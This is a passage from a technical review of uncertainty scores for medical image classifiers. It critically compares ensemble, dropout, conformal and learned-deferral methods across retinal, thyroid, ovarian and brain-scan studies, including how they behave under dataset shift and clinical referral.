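Tan and colleagues compared the ensemble's mean with its variance as ways to find missed disease. They considered a clinic where a person already checks every photograph the ensemble classifies as diseased. The remaining danger is a diseased eye classified as healthy, so they ranked only the "healthy" predictions and sent the most uncertain ones for review. One ranking used the distance between the mean probability and the cut-off, and the other used the variance among members.

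Their best ensemble combined ten networks of two designs, trained on different subsets of the images and at different resolutions. Reviewing the most uncertain 5% of its "healthy" answers reduced missed cases by 29.08% when ranked by the mean and 26.14% when ranked by the variance. The paper gives 1,918 and 1,997 people alongside these percentages, which fit only if they count the cases still missed after review. The ensemble must therefore have missed about 2,704 cases before review, which found 786 of them using the mean and 707 using the variance.

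They also tried reviewing every answer that either score selected, but this found few more missed cases than the mean alone, so the variance mostly selected the same patients. The mean also had a modest advantage with dropout and test-time augmentation. Jebeli and colleagues later found the same ranking with their ensembles of output layers, whereas Leibig and colleagues had found that spread and entropy worked about equally well.

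Ranking "healthy" answers by the mean selects the photographs with the highest disease probabilities below the cut-off. A clinic would review exactly the same photographs if it lowered the cut-off instead, so a more cautious screening threshold would achieve the same 29% reduction.

Tan and colleagues support their result with a theorem. They assume that members' probabilities for a photograph follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1, and that its two parameters have the same sum $c$ for every photograph. The variance among members is then

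$$\sigma^2 = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{1+c}$$

where $\mu$ is their mean. Under this assumption, variance carries no information that the mean lacks, and an infinitely large ensemble would rank photographs identically by either. For a finite ensemble, they derive an upper limit on the chance that each score puts two photographs in the wrong order, and the limit is lower for the mean.

The theorem is weaker evidence for the mean than it looks, and the experiment is better evidence. The theorem's assumption excludes patients with the same averaged probability but different amounts of disagreement, who are the patients for whom disagreement is supposed to help. The comparison of limits also depends on the size of the gap between two photographs' scores. Multiplying every variance by 100 would widen that gap without changing any ranking, so a wider gap doesn't by itself make one score better.

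### Scores that learn from past mistakes

Entropy and top probability use fixed formulas, whereas a learned score is trained on examples of right and wrong predictions to recognize mistakes. FD-Shifts included one called ConfidNet, which adds a component to the network and trains it to estimate the probability that the network gives to the true class. Its developers had reported a better failure AUROC than the top probability of a dropout average on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Jaeger and colleagues reproduced that result, but dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and the dropout average had a lower AURC than ConfidNet on both datasets. On iWildCam, ConfidNet had an AURC of 143, compared with 62.3 for the top probability of one ordinary network.

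Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, learn which classes a network tends to confuse. Their score, Rel-U, is

$$s(x) = \sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\, p_i\, p_j$$

The weight $d_{ij}$ is 0 when $i$ and $j$ are the same class. For different classes, it is proportional to

$$\max\Bigl(0,\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[p_i p_j \mid \text{wrong}\bigr] - (1-\lambda)\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[p_i p_j \mid \text{right}\bigr]\Bigr)$$

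The two averages come from labelled cases that the network didn't train on, and $\lambda$ sets their relative importance. A pair of classes gets a high weight if the network tends to divide its probability between them when it is wrong. Suppose the weight is 1 for cats and dogs and 0.2 for cats and trucks. A prediction of 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog then scores 0.42, while 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for truck scores 0.084, even though both predictions have the same entropy and top probability.

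With two classes there is only one pair, so the Rel-U score is a multiple of $p(1-p)$. Unless that pair's weight is zero, the score ranks cases in the same order as entropy. A clinic that classifies photographs as healthy or diseased would therefore gain nothing by using Rel-U instead of entropy. Rel-U also can't flag a wrong answer that has a probability of 1, because the product of any two different classes' probabilities is then zero.

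Dadalto and colleagues measured the share of wrong answers that a system accepts when its threshold keeps 95% of the right ones. They compared Rel-U with top probability, ODIN (which is based on top probability) and Doctor (which uses $1-\sum_k p_k^2$). For the tuned versions, they used labelled cases to adjust a temperature and a small change to the input image. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

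| Network and data | Top probability | ODIN, tuned | Doctor, untuned | Doctor, tuned | Rel-U, untuned | Rel-U, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | 32.7 | 24.5 | 31.1 | 21.5 | 32.7 | 18.3 |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-100 | 45.1 | 41.7 | 44.4 | 41.5 | 45.7 | 41.5 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 25.8 | 19.4 | 24.3 | 14.3 | 26.2 | 14.1 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 42.9 | 38.3 | 40.0 | 34.9 | 40.6 | 32.7 |

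Before tuning, Rel-U did slightly worse than Doctor in every row and about as well as plain top probability, so most of its advantage over top probability on these networks came from the tuning. The learned weights helped much more on a badly calibrated ImageNet network, where untuned Rel-U accepted 51.7% of the errors and Doctor 76.0%. After temperature scaling, Rel-U accepted 53.0% and Doctor 55.4%. Dadalto and colleagues also report that failure AUROC was similar among the methods, so the gains in the table concern one region of the ranking.

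The largest reported improvement from a learned score comes from Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues in *DEGRE* (AAAI 2026). They use a validation set to train a small second network, the gate, to predict whether an ensemble's answer is wrong. They report that the gate's score reduced AURC by an average of 68.2% compared with a standard ensemble across twelve collections of medical scans.

The baseline in this comparison is a standard ensemble that ranks cases by its top probability after temperature scaling. The gate receives two inputs, the top probability and what the researchers call disagreement. They calculate disagreement as the entropy of the averaged distribution, so neither input shows whether the members agree. With two classes, the top probability determines this entropy, so the second input adds no information. If the gate's estimated chance of error always falls as top probability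 rises, it ranks cases in the same order as the baseline and has the same AURC. It can improve on the baseline only by learning an exception to this pattern, for example that answers at 0.97 are wrong more often than answers at 0.90.

A large gain from such a pattern would be surprising, and the paper suggests another explanation. DEGRE takes a weighted average that favours more reliable members, which can change the answers as well as the scores. If the baseline weights all members equally, part of the gain could come from the weights. On scans for bleeding inside the skull, the baseline's AURC also worsened from 0.0087 with three networks to 0.0221 with five, although adding networks normally helps. Nguyen Hong and colleagues emphasise that DEGRE with three networks, at 0.0031, was seven times better than the five-network baseline, but it was less than three times better than the three-network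 baseline.

Some of the test sets were tiny. The referral rates for one collection of head scans are all multiples of one thirtieth, so it probably had 30 test images, and the accuracies imply that the five-network ensemble misclassified about three of them. DEGRE reduced AURC on this set from 0.0334 to 0.0089. With 30 images, moving one mistake from the middle of the ranking to near the bottom lowers AURC by about 0.02, which is most of the reported reduction.

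The paper reports AURC for six of the twelve collections. On those six, AURC fell by an average of about 55% with three networks and 52% with five. On two of the brain collections, the five-network baseline had an AURC of 0.0003 or less, so reductions of 33% and 50% amount to a change of 0.0001 each. In a further test on two collections, a fixed rule that combined confidence with "disagreement" did better than the baseline on one and worse on the other.

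A convincing test of the gate would apply it and top probability to the same weighted average, so that both ranked the same answers. For a two-class task, the researchers could then plot the gate's output against top probability. If the output never rose as top probability increased, the gate would have learned to rank answers by top probability, and any remaining difference in AURC could come only from ties or rounding.

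## Do scores and thresholds hold when the data change?

Most of the comparisons so far rank a fixed set of test cases and cover every possible threshold, but a clinic has to pick one threshold in advance, using cases it already has. If its patients or cameras then change, the score may separate errors from correct predictions less well. Even if it separates them equally well, a clinic that keeps the old threshold may refer a different share of cases and accept more wrong predictions.

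### Setting a threshold in advance

A clinic that refers a fixed share of cases, such as the least confident 20%, can set its threshold from the scores alone, so a new hospital can reset the threshold with its own unlabelled photographs. This rule controls how many cases clinicians receive but does not guarantee anything about errors, and finding out how many remain requires labels.

Choosing a threshold to meet a target error rate does require labels. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 labelled photographs and wants at most 5% errors among those it keeps. It finds a threshold that keeps 800 photographs with 40 errors, exactly 5%. But the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 6.5%, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. Trying many thresholds makes the problem worse, because the clinic is more likely to choose one that had few errors in this sample by chance.

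In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv turned such a target into a guarantee. For a threshold that keeps $n$ labelled cases with $e$ errors, they find the largest error rate $b$ that is still plausible by solving

$$\sum_{j=0}^{e} \binom{n}{j}\, b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \delta'$$

The left side is the chance of seeing $e$ or fewer errors if the true error rate were $b$. The procedure finds the threshold by repeated halving, which takes about $\log_2 m$ steps with $m$ labelled cases, and divides the permitted chance of failure equally among the steps. With 1,000 cases and a permitted chance of 5%, there are ten steps, so $\delta'$ is 0.005. If a threshold keeps 700 photographs with 20 errors, the observed error rate is 2.9% and $b$ is 4.9%, so the threshold meets a target error rate of 5%. On ImageNet, the procedure could guarantee an error rate of 2% with 99.9% confidence while keeping almost 60% of the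 photographs, counting an answer as right if the true category was among the network's top five.

### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction, which Jebeli and colleagues also used, returns a set of classes instead of a single answer. The set contains the right class with a probability that the clinic chooses, such as 90%. The procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside $n$ labelled cases that the network didn't train on, and choose a permitted miss rate $\alpha$.
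2. For each of these cases, compute $s_i = 1 - p_{y_i}(x_i)$, where $p_{y_i}(x_i)$ is the probability that the network gave to the right class. A high score means that the network did badly.
3. Sort the scores and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the smallest. Call it $\hat q$.
4. For a new case, return every class with a probability of at least $1 - \hat q$.

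With 99 cases and $\alpha = 0.1$, $\hat q$ is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, a class needs a probability of at least 0.3 to enter the set. A photograph with a disease probability of 0.85 gets a set containing only "diseased". One with a probability of 0.60 gets a set containing both classes, and the clinic refers it.

If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 others, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than $\hat q$, in which case the set includes the right class. This guarantee holds even if the network's probabilities are badly wrong. It requires only that the cases be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely.

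With two classes and $\hat q$ at 0.7, the set contains a single class exactly when the top probability exceeds 0.7. Conformal prediction therefore refers the same cases as a threshold on top probability, and it can't improve the ranking. The 90% guarantee covers all sets, including those that contain both classes, so accuracy on the answers the clinic keeps can be lower. Suppose 900 of 1,000 sets contain the right class and 200 sets contain both classes. Those 200 can't be wrong, so all 100 misses fall among the other 800, an error rate of 12.5%. The guarantee is also an average over patients. If 10% of patients have the disease, a system could reach 90% by returning "healthy" for everyone. Computing a separate $\hat q$ for each class prevents this, provided there are enough labelled cases of disease.

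| Rule | What it controls | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed share | Share of cases referred | New scores have the same distribution as the old ones |
| Target error rate with a confidence bound | Error rate among retained cases | Labelled and new cases are independent draws from one population |
| Split conformal prediction | Chance that the set contains the right class | Labelled and new cases are exchangeable |

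A new hospital can violate all three assumptions. Suppose the classifier gave the right class a probability below 0.3 for 10% of photographs at the old hospital, but a blurrier camera at the new one raises this to 25%. The sets will then miss the right class for a quarter of patients, and a clinician who sees only the sets cannot tell. The same can happen with an identical camera if the patients differ, for example if more of them have early disease. Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 that weighting the labelled cases can restore the conformal guarantee when only the mix of inputs has changed and the hospital knows how it has changed. Weighting does not help if the new images resemble none of the old ones.

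### Corrupted images

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under dataset shift. They trained networks on ordinary photographs, then tested them on copies damaged in 16 ways, such as blur and noise, at five intensities each. They also trained a network to predict ad clicks and simulated shift by replacing some of its input values at random.

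The table gives the median and 75th percentile of expected calibration error across cases. Temperature scaling used uncorrupted validation data.

| Data and severity | One network | One network, temperature scaling | Monte Carlo dropout | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.174 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet, median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
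| ImageNet, upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.109 | 0.053 |
| Advertisements, median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.085 | 0.100 |
| Advertisements, upper quartile | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.116 | 0.141 |

Damage to the inputs lowers accuracy more than confidence, and a temperature chosen on ordinary data can't correct for that. On the advertisements, temperature scaling made calibration worse than leaving the network unadjusted. Ensembles performed best on damaged photographs. On the advertisements, they had better Brier scores than a single network but were no better calibrated.

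These results concern calibration, which matters for a fixed threshold even when the scores still rank errors as well as before. For example, a clinic might keep every answer with a probability of at least 0.9 because such answers were 95% accurate last year. If blur then lowers their accuracy but not their probability, more errors will pass the threshold. The ranking also deteriorates. In the FD-Shifts benchmark, corruption quadrupled the AURC of top probability on CIFAR-100.

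Ovadia and colleagues also tested whether an ensemble does well simply because it is bigger. Doubling the number of filters in each layer of a single network did not improve calibration or accuracy under medium or heavy damage. A much wider network might still have matched the ensemble, since doubling the filters only roughly quadruples the weights, while an ensemble of ten has ten times as many. The result therefore may not conflict with Abe and colleagues' finding that a larger network can match an ensemble.

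In the hardest test, networks trained to recognise ten classes of bacteria from DNA also had to classify sequences from 60 other classes. The ensemble did best, but fewer than 65% of its answers with a probability of at least 0.9 were right.

### Retinas from another country, and sicker ones

Artificial blur may not resemble the changes that occur when a system moves between hospitals. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2021) introduced two more realistic tests, together called RETINA, which use retinal photographs and count moderate or worse retinopathy as disease.

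For the country shift, the training set was 35,126 photographs from the United States and the test set was 2,929 from India, which were taken with different equipment and are visibly noisier. For the severity shift, the training set excluded all severe and proliferative cases (grades 3 and 4), and the test set was 3,524 of those cases. The training photographs therefore included moderate disease but not, for example, bleeding into the fluid that fills the eye. Every eye in this test set has advanced disease, so every error is a missed case.

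The uncertainty score is the entropy of the averaged prediction, with five random runs for dropout and three networks in each ensemble. The figures for severe disease come from the 2022 edition of *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*. The last column is calculated from the two accuracies. Referring half of the photographs at random would leave 50% of the errors.

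| Test photographs | Method | Accuracy, none referred | Accuracy, half referred | Share of errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | One network | 88.6% | 95.9% | 18% |
| United States | Monte Carlo dropout | 90.9% | 97.4% | 14% |
| United States | Ensemble of three | 90.3% | 97.2% | 14% |
| India | One network | 86.2% | 87.6% | 45% |
| India | Monte Carlo dropout | 86.8% | 88.1% | 45% |
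| India | Ensemble of three | 87.5% | 92.4% | 30% |
| Severe disease | One network | 74.4% | 93.2% | 13% |
| Severe disease | Monte Carlo dropout | 86.4% | 99.5% | 2% |
| Severe disease | Ensemble of three | 74.5% | 89.8% | 20% |

Referral worked well on severe disease. The ensemble would have missed about 900 of the 3,524 eyes without referral, and about 180 after referring the most uncertain half. Dropout did much better, with about 480 misses before referral and 9 after. Much of its lead existed before referral, and averaging five runs is unlikely to explain a gap of 12 percentage points. The difference may come from training, because the dropout networks were trained with dropout and the single networks and the ensemble apparently were not.

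On the Indian photographs, referral by one network's entropy was barely better than chance. Band and colleagues judge most methods more harshly because the AUC of the retained photographs fell as the system referred more. The ensemble's AUC fell from 94.2% with no referrals to 91.2% after referring half and 67.4% after referring 70%. But the AUC also depends on which photographs remain, just as kappa did in the Finnish study. Counting errors is more direct, and it shows that the ensemble's entropy still helped. Referring half the photographs left about 111 of the ensemble's roughly 366 errors, compared with 183 after random referral. Jaskari and colleagues had also found that referral by an ensemble's entropy improved agreement with doctors on photographs from this collection.

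The ranking did fail among the most confident answers. When the ensemble referred 70% of the Indian photographs instead of 50%, its accuracy on the rest fell from 92.4% to 90.1%. It had misclassified only about 24 of the roughly 586 additional photographs it referred (4%), compared with 10% of those that remained. A clinic that referred more cases because the photographs came from a new country would have sent its specialists cases that were less likely to be misclassified than the ones it kept.

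The clinic would not have detected the problem through two common checks, measuring performance and comparing entropy. With no referrals, the ensemble's AUC was higher on the Indian photographs than on the American ones (94.2% against 90.3%). Nearly every method met the British screening standard in India, while only the dropout methods met it in the United States. Entropy was, if anything, lower on the unfamiliar Indian photographs. A randomly chosen Indian photograph had higher entropy than a randomly chosen American one only 42% of the time with the ensemble and 38% with dropout.

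Band and colleagues suggest reading a referral rate off such curves, for instance the lowest rate that gives 95% accuracy. This works only if the curve comes from patients like those the clinic will see. RETINA also recomputes the threshold for each test set so that it refers exactly the chosen share. It therefore tests whether the ranking holds when the data shift, but not how a fixed threshold would perform.

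### A thyroid system with frozen thresholds

Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*. Thyroid nodules are common and mostly benign, and doctors use ultrasound to decide which ones need a fine-needle biopsy. The researchers built a system that suggests no biopsy, recommends one, or sends the image to a radiologist.

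They used TN5000, a public collection of 5,000 ultrasound images of which 3,574 show malignant nodules. They divided it into five parts and tested on each part in turn. From the other 4,000 images they took 3,000 to train five networks, 400 to decide when to stop training, 200 to calibrate each network and 400 to set the thresholds. A new image then goes through two stages:

1. The system computes the mutual information of the five calibrated predictions and sends the image to a radiologist if it exceeds a threshold. In the main version, this gate let through the 80% of the threshold-setting images on which the networks disagreed least.
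2. For images that pass, the system compares the averaged probability of malignancy with two cut-offs. Below the lower one it suggests no biopsy, above the upper one it recommends a biopsy, and in between it sends the image to a radiologist.

The lower cut-off was the highest value at which at least 98% of the images cleared as not needing a biopsy were benign. The upper one was the lowest value at which at least 95% of the images recommended for biopsy were malignant. Sadib and colleagues call these percentages targets rather than guarantees, and the sample was too small for a guarantee. The system cleared about 9% of the 400 images, or about 35. Even if none of those 35 were malignant, the true share of malignant images among those cleared could be as high as 8%. Showing with 95% confidence that this share is at most 2% would take 149 cleared images, none of them malignant. With so few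 cleared images, the lower cut-off was also unstable, ranging from 0.010 to 0.378 across the five rounds.

On TN5000, the system sent 31.14% of images to a radiologist and cleared 443, of which 14 were malignant. Those 14 were 0.39% of all malignant images but 3.2% of cleared images, so the system slightly missed its 2% target even on familiar data.

Mutual information was the worst of the three scores at ranking errors. Its AURC was 0.045, against 0.036 for the variance among members and 0.031 for top probability (equivalent here to predictive entropy). Mutual information is low for images on which all five networks give a probability near 0.5, so it misses them. The probability cut-offs catch these images at the second stage, which probably explains why the complete systems differed less than the rankings. The system cleared 14 malignant images with mutual information at the gate, about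 eight with variance and about five with top probability, and sent a similar share of images to radiologists in each case.

The study also compared the ensemble with its fully fine-tuned members. When both were scored by top probability, averaging lowered AURC from 0.0324 to 0.0310, a small but statistically clear difference. The ensemble was also slightly better at diagnosis.

### Did it fail safely?

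The researchers then trained five more networks on TN5000, froze every threshold, and tested the system on 614 images from TN3K, another public collection. AUC fell from 0.938 to 0.787, and expected calibration error rose from 0.014 to 0.190. For this test they had chosen a stricter gate, meant to pass 50% of images instead of 80%. It passed only 20.5%, and the system sent 83.7% of images to a radiologist. With the 80% gate, which allows a fair comparison between the two collections, the system sent 63.0% of TN3K images to a radiologist, compared with 31.14% on TN5000.

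| | TN5000, 80% gate | TN3K, 80% gate | TN3K, 50% gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to a radiologist | 1,557 of 5,000 | 387 of 614 | 514 of 614 |
| Biopsy recommended | 3,000 | 221 | 94 |
| Cleared of biopsy | 443 | 6 | 6 |
| Malignant images cleared | 14 of 3,574 | 0 of 236 | 0 of 236 |
| Benign images recommended for biopsy | 148 of 1,426 | 83 of 378 | 22 of 378 |

The system cleared none of the 236 malignant images in TN3K, so the chance of it clearing a malignant image like these is at most about 1.3%, with 95% confidence. The results are much weaker evidence that a patient should trust a clearance. All six clearances were correct, but with so few, as many as 39% of cleared nodules could be malignant.

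On TN3K, the system avoided missing cancers mainly by clearing very few images. It cleared less than 2% of benign images, compared with 30% on TN5000. With the 80% gate, it recommended biopsies for 22% of benign images, up from 10% on TN5000, and only 62% of its biopsy recommendations were for malignant nodules. Some drop in that share was expected because malignant nodules make up 38% of TN3K and 71% of TN5000. However, the share would have been about 83% if the system had handled benign and malignant nodules as it did on TN5000. The rest of the drop reflects worse predictions.

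So the system still protected against missed cancers, but not against unnecessary biopsies. The first result may be partly due to the direction of the shift. The calibration step had fitted the networks to a collection in which most nodules were malignant, and on TN3K they classified 58% of images as malignant when 38% were. When predicted probabilities of malignancy are too high, they rarely fall below the lower cut-off. A system calibrated where cancer is rare and then used in a hospital where it is common would tend to underestimate those probabilities, and could clear malignant nodules with the same thresholds.

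The disagreement gate did respond to the new images, passing 20.5% of them instead of the intended 50%. That is a better response than entropy's on the Indian retinas. But the study compared mutual information with the other scores only on TN5000, so it doesn't show whether disagreement ranks errors better on unfamiliar images, where its supporters expect it to help most. One collection also marked nodules with boxes and the other with outlines, so some of the shift may come from how the researchers cropped the images. TN5000 has no patient identifiers, so images of the same patient could be on both sides of a split, which would make the results on familiar data look better than they should.

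### Why every network can be wrong together

If five networks each misclassified 10% of images and their mistakes were independent, all five would be wrong on one image in 100,000. If a shared cause accounts for half of each network's mistakes, all of them are wrong on at least 5% of images, however many networks the ensemble has.

The members of a deep ensemble usually learn from the same images, so they can make the same mistakes. If most malignant nodules in the collection came from one scanner that prints a small mark in the corner, any network can reduce its loss by using the mark, whatever its random starting weights. If all five networks rely on the mark, they will call benign nodules malignant at a hospital that uses that scanner for every patient. The thyroid networks also started from the same pretrained weights and kept most of them fixed for the first 15 passes through the data.

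Softmax can also hide disagreement between networks. Suppose three networks compute the logit for disease by multiplying an image feature by 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. The feature never exceeds 2 in the training data, and at 2 the networks give probabilities of 0.83, 0.88 and 0.92. A new camera with higher contrast produces a value of 8. The logits are then 6.4, 8.0 and 9.6, four times as far apart, but the probabilities are all above 0.998. Entropy and mutual information both fall almost to zero, even though the input is far outside the training range. Real networks are not this simple, and their predictions often do diverge on unfamiliar inputs, as Gal and Ghahramani's argument for averaging assumes. But the divergence is visible in the scores only if some networks change their answer or lose confidence.

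### What local recalibration can repair

A hospital that labels some of its own cases can repair part of the damage. The easiest part is a change in how common the disease is. If malignant nodules look the same in both places and only their share differs, from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, the correct adjustment to the odds of malignancy is:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

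For the move from TN5000 to TN3K, the correction multiplies the odds by 0.25, so a probability of 0.80 becomes 0.50 and 0.10 becomes 0.03. The hospital must then choose its cut-offs again, because an image corrected to 0.03 could fall below the old lower cut-off and be cleared.

A correction fitted to local labels can also fix probabilities that are too high or too low for other reasons. Unlike a new temperature, a correction that shifts all the logits changes which images have probabilities closest to 0.5, so it can improve the choice of cases to refer.

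Applying an increasing correction to the averaged probability cannot change the AUC, because the images stay in the same order. The ensemble's AUC on TN3K is 0.787, so it gives a randomly chosen benign image a higher probability of malignancy than a randomly chosen malignant one about 21% of the time. Recalibration would make the probabilities better match how often disease occurs, but the system would still have to refer a great many images to keep its error rate low. Mistakes that all the networks make with high confidence would also remain among the confident answers, unless the hospital lowered the confidence assigned to all answers with similar scores.

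Local labels can help more if engineers use them earlier. The 2022 edition of the RETINA paper describes using some validation photographs from the shifted population to help choose training settings, such as the learning rate, while still training only on the original data. For severe disease, this raised the ensemble's accuracy with no referrals from 74.5% to 83.1%, so the ensemble missed about a third fewer cases. For the Indian photographs, accuracy rose only from 87.5% to 88.3%.

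Restoring a guarantee takes more labels than restoring calibration. To show that at most 2% of cleared nodules are malignant, a hospital needs those 149 cleared images with no malignancy among them. At the rate of 6 clearances in 614 images, it would have to label about 15,000 images, although locally chosen cut-offs might clear a larger share and so require fewer labels. The guarantee then lasts only while patients and equipment stay the same. Between rounds of labelling, a hospital can monitor the share of cases its system refers, which needs no labels. In the thyroid study, the jump in referrals would have revealed the problem at once. On the Indian retinas, a threshold carried over from the United States would probably have referred fewer cases than usual, and a busy clinic could easily have mistaken the drop for an improvement.

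## Does referring flagged cases improve diagnosis?

Researchers have repeatedly shown that a network's errors concentrate among cases with high entropy. Having a clinician read those cases may not help patients, because the clinician can be wrong about them too.

Suppose a system refers a share $r$ of cases. Let $e_f$ and $e_k$ be the network's error rates on the cases it flags and the cases it keeps, and let $h_f$ and $h_k$ be the clinician's error rates on the same two groups.

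| Who decides | Overall error rate |
|---|---|
| The network alone | $(1-r)\,e_k + r\,e_f$ |
| The network, with referral | $(1-r)\,e_k + r\,h_f$ |
| The clinician alone | $(1-r)\,h_k + r\,h_f$ |

Referral leads to fewer errors than using the network alone if the clinician makes fewer errors than the network on the flagged cases ($h_f < e_f$). It leads to fewer errors than using the clinician alone if the network makes fewer errors than the clinician on the remaining cases ($e_k < h_k$). In the earlier example of 1,000 retinal photographs, the network got 60 of the 200 referred photographs wrong and 40 of the other 800. A clinician who misread 20 of the referred photographs would reduce the total from 100 errors to 60. But if the same clinician would misread only 24 of the other 800, reading all 1,000 would result in 44 errors. Referral would then make diagnosis less accurate than it was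 before the clinic had a network, although the clinician would read 80% fewer photographs.

A study of stored images can measure the network's error rates on flagged cases ($e_f$) and kept cases ($e_k$). If errors are concentrated among the flagged cases, the network must be more accurate on the kept cases than on the whole set, so these are not separate findings unless the threshold was set on different cases. Measuring clinicians' error rate on flagged cases ($h_f$) requires clinicians to diagnose them, and that rate may change once they know the network flagged the case.

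### How strongly errors concentrate

The strongest concentration of errors among high-entropy cases was in ultrasound images of the ovary. In *Early-fusion hybrid CNN-transformer models for multiclass ovarian tumor ultrasound classification*, Garcia-Atutxa, Martínez-Más and colleagues (2025) classified 1,469 images from one Beijing hospital as normal or as one of seven kinds of cyst or tumour. They ranked the images from lowest to highest entropy and divided them into ten equal groups. The error rate was negligible in the first five groups, about 2% in the seventh, 8% in the ninth and 43% in the tenth. Garcia-Atutxa and colleagues suggest automating about 90% of cases and sending the rest to a clinician.

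If the error rate never falls from one group to the next, the tenth group holds roughly 70% to 80% of all errors. Referring that group to a clinician would leave an error rate of about 1.3% to 2.2% among the other images. The clinician would read 147 images, 84 of which the network had classified correctly.

Garcia-Atutxa and colleagues don't say whether they calculated entropy from their best single network or from their weighted average of three networks. They probably used the average, because their figures imply an overall error rate of about 6%, which is closer to the average's 6.7% than to the single network's 7.9%. They also don't describe using separate data to choose the 10% cut-off.

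Two details make the result less impressive. Most mistakes confused one cystic mass with a similar one, and the network found all the carcinomas, so referral would mainly correct the labels of benign masses. The network also did best on the four rarest classes (finding 97% to 100% of cases) and worst on the four most common (82% to 89%), although networks usually do worse on rare classes. The researchers duplicated rare images for training, and copies that leaked into the test images would produce this pattern, but the researchers report making the copies only after splitting the data. Testing the network on images from another hospital would remove this doubt.

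Errors were much less concentrated among high-entropy images in a study of liver cancer screening. In *AI enhanced diagnostic accuracy and workload reduction in hepatocellular carcinoma screening*, Lu, She and colleagues (2025) used one network to find lesions on ultrasound images and another to classify them as benign or malignant. The second network made 487 errors on 3,035 images. About half of them, 246, were on the 2,381 images with an entropy below 0.1 bits, which with two classes means a top probability above about 0.987. About 10% of these near-certain predictions were wrong. Referring the other 654 images would have caught only the remaining 241 errors.

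Some researchers define uncertainty in a way that a clinic couldn't use. In *Uncertainty Quantification of Central Canal Stenosis Deep Learning Classifier*, Brenzikofer, Monzon and colleagues (2026) used a network to grade the narrowing of the spinal canal at 1,480 discs on MRI scans, averaging 25 dropout runs. Discs it graded wrongly had markedly higher predictive entropy. But the researchers classed cases as "highly uncertain" by how much the probability of the correct grade varied across the runs, with a different cut-off for each correct grade, so a clinic would need to know the diagnosis before deciding whether to refer the patient.

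### Accuracy of the answers that remain

Raghu, Schlesinger and colleagues (2023), in *ECG-guided non-invasive estimation of pulmonary congestion in patients with heart failure*, trained one network to judge from an electrocardiogram, age and sex whether pressure on the left side of the heart exceeded 18 mmHg. High pressure there is a warning sign in heart failure, and doctors measure it best by threading a catheter into the pulmonary artery. The researchers used the entropy of the network's single prediction, without averaging, and set their entropy cut-offs on patients outside the test set, as a clinic would have to. They tested the network on 1,441 records from the same hospital and 2,725 from another. The table gives the AUC, for which 0.5 is no better than guessing.

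| Patients | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Entropy below the 90th percentile | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Entropy above the 90th percentile | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Entropy below the 75th percentile | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Entropy above the 75th percentile | 0.57 | 0.60 |

Much of the fall in AUC to 0.50 would happen with any network, because the patients in the top tenth all have probabilities near 0.5, which gives little basis for ranking them. Even if a network were perfectly calibrated, its AUC would be only 0.53 within a group of patients whose probabilities were spread evenly from 0.45 to 0.55. Removing patients in the middle of the range also raises the AUC for those who remain.

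Raghu and colleagues measured accuracy for patients who had two or more catheter measurements. At the first hospital, average accuracy rose from 79% for all 136 such patients to about 87% when the researchers kept only predictions with entropy below the 75th percentile. The gain was smaller at the second hospital, where the network was new, with accuracy rising from 76% to a little over 80%.

In *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction*, Sharma (2026) tested two network designs that classify scans as showing one of three kinds of brain tumour or no tumour. Sharma averaged each network's predictions over 20 dropout runs and ranked 1,112 test scans by the entropy of the average. Referring the most uncertain 5% raised accuracy from about 96% on all scans to about 98% on the rest. For one of the designs, this means that the 56 referred scans included about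 21 of the 43 errors. Sharma chose the 5% cutoff from the test results, without fixing an entropy threshold in advance, and called it a candidate rather than a validated rule.

The study shows how duplicates in public image collections can inflate accuracy. An early version reported 98.9% accuracy, but a third of the images were near-copies of others, and a random split had put copies in both the training and test sets. Keeping near-copies in the same set lowered accuracy to 96%. The files don't identify patients, so different scans of one person may still be in both sets.

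Sharma argues that a single pass through a network can't provide a trustworthy score. His evidence is that an extra output he trained to predict confidence settled on a nearly constant value, but he didn't make the obvious comparison of ranking the scans by the top probability of a single pass. After temperature scaling, the single pass was better calibrated than the dropout average, with an expected calibration error of at most 0.02 compared with about 0.07.

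The quality of the ranking also depended heavily on the training run. Two runs of the same design had the same accuracy (96.49%) but AURCs of 0.0027 and 0.0204. A few confident mistakes can cause a difference like this, and a clinic that trained only one network wouldn't know how well it ranked cases until it checked labelled ones.

### Training a network to defer

Flagging by entropy takes no account of the clinician. Learning to defer is a group of methods that train a network to choose between giving a diagnosis and passing the patient to an expert. Ideally, the network should defer when the expert is more likely to be right:

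$$\text{defer if } \Pr(\text{clinician right} \mid x) - c > \max_k p_k(x)$$

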